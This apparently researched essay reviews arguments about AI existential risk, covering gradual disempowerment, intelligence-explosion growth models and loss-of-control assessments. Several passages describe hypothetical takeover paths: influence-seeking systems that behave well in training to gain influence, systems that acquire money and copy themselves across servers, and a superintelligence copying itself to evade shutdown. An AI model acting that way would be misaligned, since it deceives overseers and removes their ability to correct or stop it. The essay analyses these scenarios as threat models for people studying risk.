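Burden and colleagues reduce the older case, through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, to two premises: that progress will jump to a superintelligence that can dominate the world, and that almost any goal such a system might have would lead to disaster. They doubt that such a jump will happen. Christiano has pointed out that slightly worse versions usually precede a new technology, especially when many people are trying to build it, and AI Impacts found that sudden technological jumps have been rare. But Burden and colleagues conclude that the jump "was not strictly necessary",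 because researchers have sketched plausible catastrophes without one.

If an argument for AI catastrophe loses a premise, another plausible scenario can still support its conclusion, but the catastrophe is then not as likely as before, because each scenario depends on premises of its own. Smooth progress can also be very fast. A series of doublings, each shorter than the last, is an intelligence explosion even without a jump, so rejecting the jump doesn't settle how much time people would have.

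### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes two ways people might lose control while AI spreads through the economy. He thinks a fast takeoff would make both worse, but says he is "scared even if we have several years".

One scenario starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A machine can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can score the answer. The chain then runs as follows:

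1. Companies, police forces and legislatures give AI systems goals they can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes.
2. The systems become so good at improving the numbers that the numbers stop tracking what people wanted. Reported crime falls, for example, because the systems suppress complaints.
3. People notice, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses, which works for a while.
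4. Society becomes too complicated for people to find the faults themselves, so they hand the repairs to AI systems that also pursue measurable goals.
5. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.
6. Human intentions end up with little influence over the future, perhaps without any moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

Mild versions of the first three steps already occur in schools that teach to the test. The fourth is a conjecture, and it is the best place to stop the sequence. If people can build AI tools that reliably explain what other systems are doing, they may be able to fix faults as fast as they appear. Agreements between countries could weaken the fifth step.

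Christiano's other scenario is a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn with many influence-seeking systems instead of a single dominant machine. Such systems would do well in training because that is how they gain influence, though Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce them. They would make themselves useful until society depended on so many of them that it could not recover if they failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack would then set off failures that spread from one system to the next, leaving people with machines they could not remove.

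Developers could interrupt this chain by detecting influence-seeking in training, and governments could do so by ensuring that essential services can run without AI. Small failures might also serve as warnings, but Christiano argues that people who are good at stopping small failures may never experience a medium-sized one that persuades them to invest in a real solution. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they will eventually be unable to reverse the decision, because they would have no alternative workforce and the AI workers could stop them.

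### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the familiar risk of a superintelligence causing an abrupt disaster "decisive". In an "accumulative" risk, smaller harms build up and weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it never recovers.

Her example, set in 2040, does not require a superintelligent machine. Deepfakes have destroyed trust in the news, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers can break into computer systems through people's refrigerators. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

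People could interrupt this chain almost anywhere, for instance by isolating power grids from one another. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. She does not specify the critical thresholds, so these bodies would not yet know when to issue a warning.

The last step of the argument, from collapse to existential catastrophe, is the weakest. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 demonstrated. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can reach almost every country within months, but since the world economy recovered, it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe has to be.

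### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of human control that could happen without a collapse, even as wealth rises. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, for example, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI takes over the work, that dependence ends, and people may lose their influence.

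| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change | Possible remedy | Drawback of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers earn money and decide what to buy | AI does the work, so wages dry up | The state shares out the profits | People depend on a state that no longer depends on them |
| State | It needs taxpayers, and soldiers who might refuse orders | AI provides the revenue and the security forces | Citizens get more direct power | Manipulated opinion affects policy more easily |
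| Culture | Ideas that ruin their human hosts tend to die out | AI creates and spreads ideas without human hosts | The state regulates AI content | The state gains power over what citizens think |

Competition drives the process. A company that insists that humans make its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and the winners can spend their profits lobbying against restrictions. No AI system has to scheme, and each may do exactly what its owner asks, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems would not be enough. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, as Moravec feared. In a milder case, people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends, as with Bostrom's "crunches", on what one thinks humanity's potential is.

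The best evidence for the argument is that states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army and ministries, so it is only a partial test.

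Governments could break the chain early by requiring human oversight of important decisions or by taxing AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. They also want statistics on AI's share of the economy, faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places most of the remedies later in the chain, such as managing how society adopts AI and meeting the needs of people who lose their jobs. Meeting those needs would prevent destitution, but it would not address the drawback in the table's first row.

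Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that would worsen the decline but leave out feedback that would restrain it. People fight back against technologies that threaten them, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike over AI in 2023. Countries also differ, and the European Union's labour protections might absorb shocks that American ones would not. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth, worldwide decline. But Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, so the history is better evidence that there would be conflict than that people would win it.

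### Loss of control beside misuse and accidents

Gradual loss of control also appears in the more official literature. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), discusses an irreversible loss of human control alongside large-scale social harms and malicious use. It describes systems with bad goals that win people's trust, acquire money and copy themselves across servers. It adds that AI would not need to plot for influence if companies, governments and armies had "freely handed over" that influence to keep up with their rivals.

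They treat self-improvement as a reason to act quickly. They write that AI already helps with programming, data collection and chip design, and that it stands out from other technologies in its potential to "progress explosively". Their account of how people might lose control of AI does not depend on self-improvement. Because nobody knows how fast AI will advance, they recommend rules that tighten automatically when systems reach certain capabilities and relax if progress slows.

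Governments asked for the International AI Safety Reports after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to the first edition, 96 experts contributed to that edition and sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They listed loss of control as a malfunction, alongside bias and unreliability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which humans lose control without AI systems undermining it. Gradual disempowerment fits the passive kind, but researchers had paid more attention to the active kind.

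The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), keeps the three categories. It says the risk of losing control depends on what AI systems can do, whether they tend to act against people's intentions, and where people deploy them. Deployment is the most practical of these to control, because a company can decide which systems an AI connects to and what it may do there without permission. For example, a customer service chatbot with no access to cloud servers can't copy itself onto them.

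The February 2026 edition concluded that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because AI agents lost track of long tasks. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so that reason is weaker now. The edition presents the automation of AI research as one reason progress might accelerate dramatically before 2030 and as something that could bring loss of control sooner, but not as a requirement for it.

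More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including nominees from over 30 countries. They may agree that a risk belongs on the list but disagree about its probability. Kasirzadeh and two of Kulveit's co-authors were in the writing group, so the edition's attention to gradual harms is not independent support for their arguments.

### Distraction and human frailty

Some critics object to any talk of AI causing extinction, whether sudden or gradual. Swoboda and colleagues took three popular objections and rewrote each as a set of premises.

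The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, gives technology executives too much say over policy, and turns politicians' attention to future systems, to the detriment of people whom AI harms now. The *Nature* editorial that Price answered took this view. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the success of ChatGPT better explains why funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in September 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data might do little about a system that seeks power.

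Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

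This is good evidence that worrying about one thing doesn't make the public worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and grant-makers, which have limited time and money. The objection hardly applies to accumulative risk anyway, because the way to interrupt Kasirzadeh's chain is to reduce present harms.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI becomes dangerous only through people's recklessness, malice or lack of foresight, which we already have good reason to reduce, so there is little need to study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues imagine separate research teams, none of them careless, whose results are dangerous only in combination. A defender could count this as frailty too, but then every technological accident would be due to frailty, and the premise would not help us decide what to do. Gradual disempowerment is an even harder case for the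 argument, because each company involved may be acting sensibly given what its competitors do. An enforceable agreement might solve that problem, but more careful managers would not.

### The chance to intervene

The third objection is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, such as declining to build it, keeping it away from weapons, or switching it off. One version adds that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, so it would have a reason to keep them alive.

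Swoboda and colleagues think opportunities to stop a superintelligence once it exists are of little use, because it could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They derive much of this from the definition of superintelligence, but being persuasive is not enough to build a chip factory. Its dependence on human workers could therefore give people some time, though only until machines could replace those workers.

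The objection is much stronger against the gradual scenarios. If people had ten independent chances to stop a disaster and a 70% probability of missing each one, they would miss all ten only about 3% of the time. But the chances are not independent, because the competitive pressure that makes a government miss one will still be there at the next. In a slow decline, no single step may look bad enough to justify stopping.

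An intelligence explosion would remove most of the time available to respond to one danger before the next arrives. Suppose a government needs 18 months to notice a danger, agree on a response and enforce it. If AI passes five dangerous milestones two years apart, the government can respond to each before the next, but if they are two months apart, AI passes all five before the first response takes effect. Some milestones might also not be visible outside the laboratory developing the AI. Christiano expects that in a fast enough takeoff the same problems would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world, so regulators could not count on first seeing an automated economy or a series of small public failures.

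The most useful decisions would then be those people make before the explosion starts, such as whether to let AI systems run AI research. Making them in time requires people to recognise the danger in advance and rival developers to hold back together. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause in AI development that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. That precedent is discouraging, but the request was voluntary, and few people at the time thought existing systems could escape control.

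## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

Better AI can do more research, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Which effect is stronger partly determines how much time people would have to respond to a dangerous AI. Since 1985, computer scientists, economists and others have written equations to compare the two.

### From words to equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. He used two equations:

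*dc/dt = Rx*

*dx/dt = 0.173cx*

*t* is time in years, *c* is the size of the computer science community (people and machines together), *x* is computing power per dollar, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Both *c* and *x* start at 1. With the constant 0.173, *x* doubles every four years if *c* stays at 1, which was roughly the pace of progress at the time.

In Solomonoff's model, researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money can buy more machine researchers. He expected that about forty years after he wrote, 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year on such machines, the research community in his equations would become infinitely large after about 11 years. Solomonoff noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and he predicted only that the community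 could grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

The machines in this model become cheaper and more numerous but not more intelligent. The model also leaves out diminishing returns, since it assumes that a community of constant size can double computing power per dollar every four years indefinitely. Bloom and his co-authors found that the chip industry had to keep increasing its research effort to sustain Moore's law, so the model makes an explosion look too easy. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested an error in the other direction: the parts of one large machine might share ideas so well that doubling its size would far more than double its scientific output.

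According to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), hardly anyone had yet tried to model machines that design cleverer machines. He thought the key question was how much further an AI can improve itself by using its latest improvement. If the returns are logarithmic, improvement soon stalls. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains about 6.9 units, and reinvesting those raises the gain only to 6.91. If the returns resemble those of the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades, AI gradually raises the growth rate, as Hanson expected.

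Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, partly because of human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. That is some evidence that improving a brain did not become drastically harder, at least for natural selection. But an AI system starts from designs that thousands of engineers have already improved, and the returns to further improvement may be quite different.

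His paper is mostly a proposal for future models. He wanted each side of the debate to write down its growth curves and state which historical facts would rule them out. He expected even a good model to answer only a few yes-or-no questions. Economists and AI forecasters have since concentrated on a narrower problem whose quantities might be measurable.

### The growth exponent

Toby Ord derives the model that many of them use in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from August 2026. He starts with an equation for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 (the sign ^ means "to the power of"):

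*dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)*

- *A* is the level of technology, and *dA/dt* is the speed at which it rises.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
- *δ* (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- *λ* (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast.
- *β* (beta), which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts its percentage growth rate by 29%, unless more researchers make up for it.

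In this equation, technology grows more slowly than exponentially if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones attributed technology's steady growth to a rising population, which supplied more and more researchers.

For AI, let *A* be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research work it does per unit of computing power. If AI does all the research and *C* is the computing power that runs it, the amount of research labour is *L = CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

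*dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)*

If the computing power stays fixed, then *δ × C^λ* is a constant, *k*, and the equation becomes:

*dA/dt = kA^r*, where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

The power *r* is the growth exponent. In Jones's model, where the researchers are human, the exponent is only 1 − *β*. AI researchers add *λ* to it because every gain in efficiency also enlarges the workforce. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 1.2.

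The table shows how *A* grows from a starting value of 1 when *k* is 1 per year.

| Years | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 98 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

When *r* is 1, growth is exponential and *A* doubles about every eight months. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into five years. The values in the three columns are close after the first year, so it would be hard to tell from only a year of rough measurements which column applied.

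Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes *A* would become infinite. The infinity means that something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, must take over before that date. Exponential growth also ends eventually, but an exponential can still describe its early stages well. The model is useful for predicting what happens before the limit. If efficiency can rise a thousandfold at most, reaching that limit takes 3.7 years when *r* is 1.2, 6.9 years when *r* is 1 and almost 15 years when *r* is 0.8.

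### Returns to software research

Finding out whether the growth exponent exceeds 1 requires comparing *λ* with *β*. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) make this comparison by asking how many times AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. They count software as having doubled when the same computers can do twice as much useful thinking.

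In one example, AI progress speeds up if the number of papers needed to double software efficiency grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling, and slows down if it grows by more. The example starts with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months, so progress slows down. If these two doublings instead take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and then just over one month. Progress then speeds up, and if the pattern continues, software efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start.

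Eth and Davidson use *r* for the returns to software research, while Ord uses it for the growth exponent. In Jones's symbols, the returns are *λ/β* and the growth exponent is 1 + *λ* − *β*. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, the returns are 1.4 and the growth exponent is 1.2. Both are above 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates. They can differ as measures of how strongly it accelerates. Halving both *λ* and *β*, for example, would leave the returns at 1.4 but lower the growth exponent to 1.1.

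Much of Eth and Davidson's evidence comes from computer vision. Between 2012 and 2022 the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled about every nine months, and the number of researchers also grew. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated returns of 1.4 from such data. Eth and Davidson also look at algorithms in general, whose efficiency typically improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. This suggests returns of around 4, but they urge particular scepticism about that figure.

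They then adjust for what such data leave out. Counting the improvements developers make after training, as well as better training methods, might double the estimate. Counting gains in the software's capability as well as its efficiency might double it again. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4. But the data come from years when researchers had more computing power every year, whereas hardware would stay fixed in a software explosion. Allowing for this, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, or from half the threshold to twice it. They still consider an explosion "at least decently likely", though the range gives little reason to expect one outcome over the other.

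Returns below 1 could still bring fast progress for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software improves roughly thirtyfold in just under a year. With returns of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the software level in the model becomes infinite in less than three months.

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, collected four later estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*: two by Ho and Whitfill, one by Davidson and Houlden, and one of his own. The table combines them with Epoch AI's figure for computer vision.

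| Field | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Efficiency on a fixed set of tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

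All but one of the central estimates exceed 1, though only one range lies entirely above 1. Half of the estimates concern computer vision, so they are not fully independent. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such estimates rest on weak data and poorly specified models, and that researchers would learn more from targeted experiments.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten would. These figures depend on assumed ranges for three uncertain quantities. One is how far efficiency can rise after AI automates AI research, which the paper puts at a factor of between one million and ten million billion. Because that range is so wide, the percentages are best read as a summary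 of Davidson and Houlden's own uncertainty.

### Growth without an asymptote

A curve that heads for infinity at a fixed date has a vertical asymptote. In the equation *dA/dt = kA^r*, growth faster than an exponential always has one, which makes it easy to assume that this is true in general. Ord shows that it is not, with the equation:

*dA/dt = A log A*

This could describe a population of AI researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each contributes slightly more as their number grows. If *A* starts at 2.7 and *t* is in years, *A* reaches about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date.

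Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on whether its doubling times have a finite sum. When the growth exponent is 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, so the sum is finite. With *A* log *A*, the doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, a series with no finite sum. Ord acknowledges that few equations fall into this narrow zone between exponential growth and an asymptote, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. A rise of nearly 200-million-fold in three years would in any case be hard for anyone living through it to distinguish from an infinite one.

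His more important correction concerns how long one round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but in practice developers have to design and train a system before it can help with the next one. If every round takes a year, only five rounds fit into five years, and *A* stays finite however much each round adds.

An asymptote requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly. If they halve each time, as in Chalmers's example, and last 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, infinitely many rounds finish within two years. *A* then becomes infinite at the end of the second year, even if each round adds just one unit. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. Ten take almost three years, a thousand take seven and a half, and the total grows without limit.

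Real rounds of improvement vary greatly in length. An AI system might improve its scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) within seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the slow parts stay the same. Eth and Davidson had pointed out that developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, they could make a system ten times larger and still train it in a third of the time. This could make rounds much shorter, but it seems very unlikely to reduce them to almost no time.

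A minimum length for each round would rule out a vertical asymptote, but progress could still be fast. Suppose each round doubles *A*, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one week. *A* would rise 64-fold in about two years and then double every week. Growth at that stage would be only exponential, but a government that needed 18 months to respond could not keep up.

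Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote, because whether there is one depends on the whole growth curve. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continues, *A* still never becomes infinite. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

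### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

AI researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of computing power. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally at first, and that automation then multiplies the labour by a million while the computing power available for experiments stays the same. In the economists' standard formula, the result depends almost entirely on *σ*:

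| *σ* | Research effort is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and labour can probably replace each other. On this reasoning, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, which means labour can replace computing power very well.

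Whitfill and Wu then replaced a company's raw computing power with the number of experiments it could afford to run at the scale of the largest AI models. Those models grew enormously over the decade, so such experiments became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. With this change, their estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

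The two estimates have opposite consequences. If *σ* is above 1, an explosion is possible whenever the growth exponent is above 1. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to decide between the estimates. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company and year, so the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate has somewhat better data, but it assumes that researchers do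 not need bigger experiments as models get bigger.

*σ* could also lie between the two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a formula in which *σ* is 1, and takes the share of research that depends on thinking to be 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending. If the other inputs stay fixed, the growth exponent becomes 1 + 0.7*λ* − *β*. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, the exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.99, which is just low enough for growth to slow down instead of accelerating.

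Much depends on whether experiments have to be nearly as large as the best existing model. Eth and Davidson give some reasons to think they don't. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that past researchers may have found many improvements because each increase in hardware let them experiment at a new scale, where there were easy discoveries to make. With fixed hardware, those easy discoveries would run out.

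Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model allows for learning from small experiments but assumes that researchers' skill at this stays constant. AI systems doing the research could weaken the bottleneck if they kept getting better at it. This possibility seems the most promising to test, since companies could compare how well successive AI systems predict the results of large training runs from small ones.

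Tadepalli's 2026 paper sets *σ* at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, which is much lower than Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate. He took the value from an existing model of AI automation, and it measures how well one research task can replace another, so it is not new support for the bottleneck. His model leaves out computing power for experiments. In his model, an explosion can still occur despite the low *σ* because the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking. Automation does not remove the need for experiments in the same way.

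### What the models leave out

The standard model's largest omission is intelligence. Its variable *A* measures how much research a given amount of computing power yields, and the model assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion". Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

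Ord regards the efficiency model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That is reasonable if the systems can already do every part of the research, as the model assumes, but otherwise the model may be too optimistic. Making AI ten times more efficient at writing code helps little if people still have to choose the research questions and can't choose them any faster.

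Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Improving capability alone is not enough because the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. He estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, which is barely above the threshold of 1. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Better measurements of efficiency would help most, since uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his result.

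The capability figure depends on a bold extrapolation, even though it looks comfortable. It is based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and he estimates how common long tasks are from METR's set of 96. On these assumptions, each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The first assumption would fail for a short task that requires unusual judgement, and the estimate would fail for a research field with many more long projects than METR's set suggests.

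There is no agreed scale for intelligence that could replace efficiency in the equations, and the choice of scale can make an explosion appear or disappear, as with Hutter's chess scores. Ord notes that METR's measure could in principle become infinite. A system with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly from a few examples. Even unlimited computing power might not make present methods work well in fields where nobody can check the answers automatically.

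The basic equation also places no upper limit on progress, although where that limit lies matters a great deal for existential risk. Progress might stop at the limits of today's chips, neural networks or available training data, long before it reached the limits of intelligence. Knowing that the growth exponent was 1.2 would not be enough to predict whether AI would end up slightly or vastly better than human researchers.

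The equations also leave out people's decisions. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments might restrict AI research when progress seemed frightening and relax the restrictions when it slowed, as many tightened and eased lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic. Growth could then stay close to exponential whatever the values of *λ* and *β*. Eth and Davidson recommend that companies agree in advance on a maximum speed, perhaps five times the recent rate of software progress, and stay below it until they have specific precautions in place.

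## The September 2026 paper on automated AI research

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* combined the growth models with data from inside AI companies and addressed the result to governments. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published it on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Scientists at AI companies see evidence that outsiders don't. They may also gain when people believe their companies' products are powerful, though that motive doesn't fit well with asking governments for the means to slow those companies down.

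Chan and his co-authors define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. They focus on software because a developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

### The argument and its frictions

The argument is the familiar software feedback loop, in which AI systems add to the research workforce that builds their successors. To calculate the size of that workforce, Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the second figure is wrong by a factor of ten in either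 direction. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than present ones and that all of OpenAI's capacity goes to research, including the part that now serves customers.

Four kinds of friction could stop this workforce from causing an intelligence explosion. The table gives the replies to each and the main gap in the evidence.

| Friction | Why it might not prevent an explosion | What nobody knows yet |
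|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Central estimates of the returns to software research run from 1.2 to 1.9, above the threshold of 1 | Whether the true figure is above 1, since two of the three ranges extend below it |
| Research needs computing power and data | Small experiments predict some large results, and models can learn from their own checked attempts | Whether experiments must grow as models grow, and how well such learning works outside fields like mathematics and coding |
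| Some tasks resist automation | In theory, fast enough automation of the other tasks can outweigh them | Which tasks these are, and how much they would slow research |
| Training runs can take three months or more | Developers can keep improving a model after its main training | How far such improvements can go |

Only the first reply rests on direct estimates, and Chan and his co-authors call the overall evidence preliminary and mixed. They conclude only that there is a coherent route to an explosion that the evidence doesn't rule out, and that the stakes justify preparing for one.

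### Tenfold in seventeen months

A supplement to the paper estimates how fast progress could accelerate once AI does all the research. It uses the standard growth equation and averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

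The value of *λ* is surprisingly high. A *λ* above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, yet Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. Halving both numbers leaves the returns to research unchanged at about 1.4, but a tenfold acceleration then needs 17 doublings and takes about 32 months, which is still fast but nearly twice as long as with the original values.

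The supplement acknowledges much the same gaps in the historical data as Eth and Davidson did. It adds that economists have tested such equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. However, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of researchers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is easy to count, but writing it is only part of research. In September 2026, the company published a broader index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

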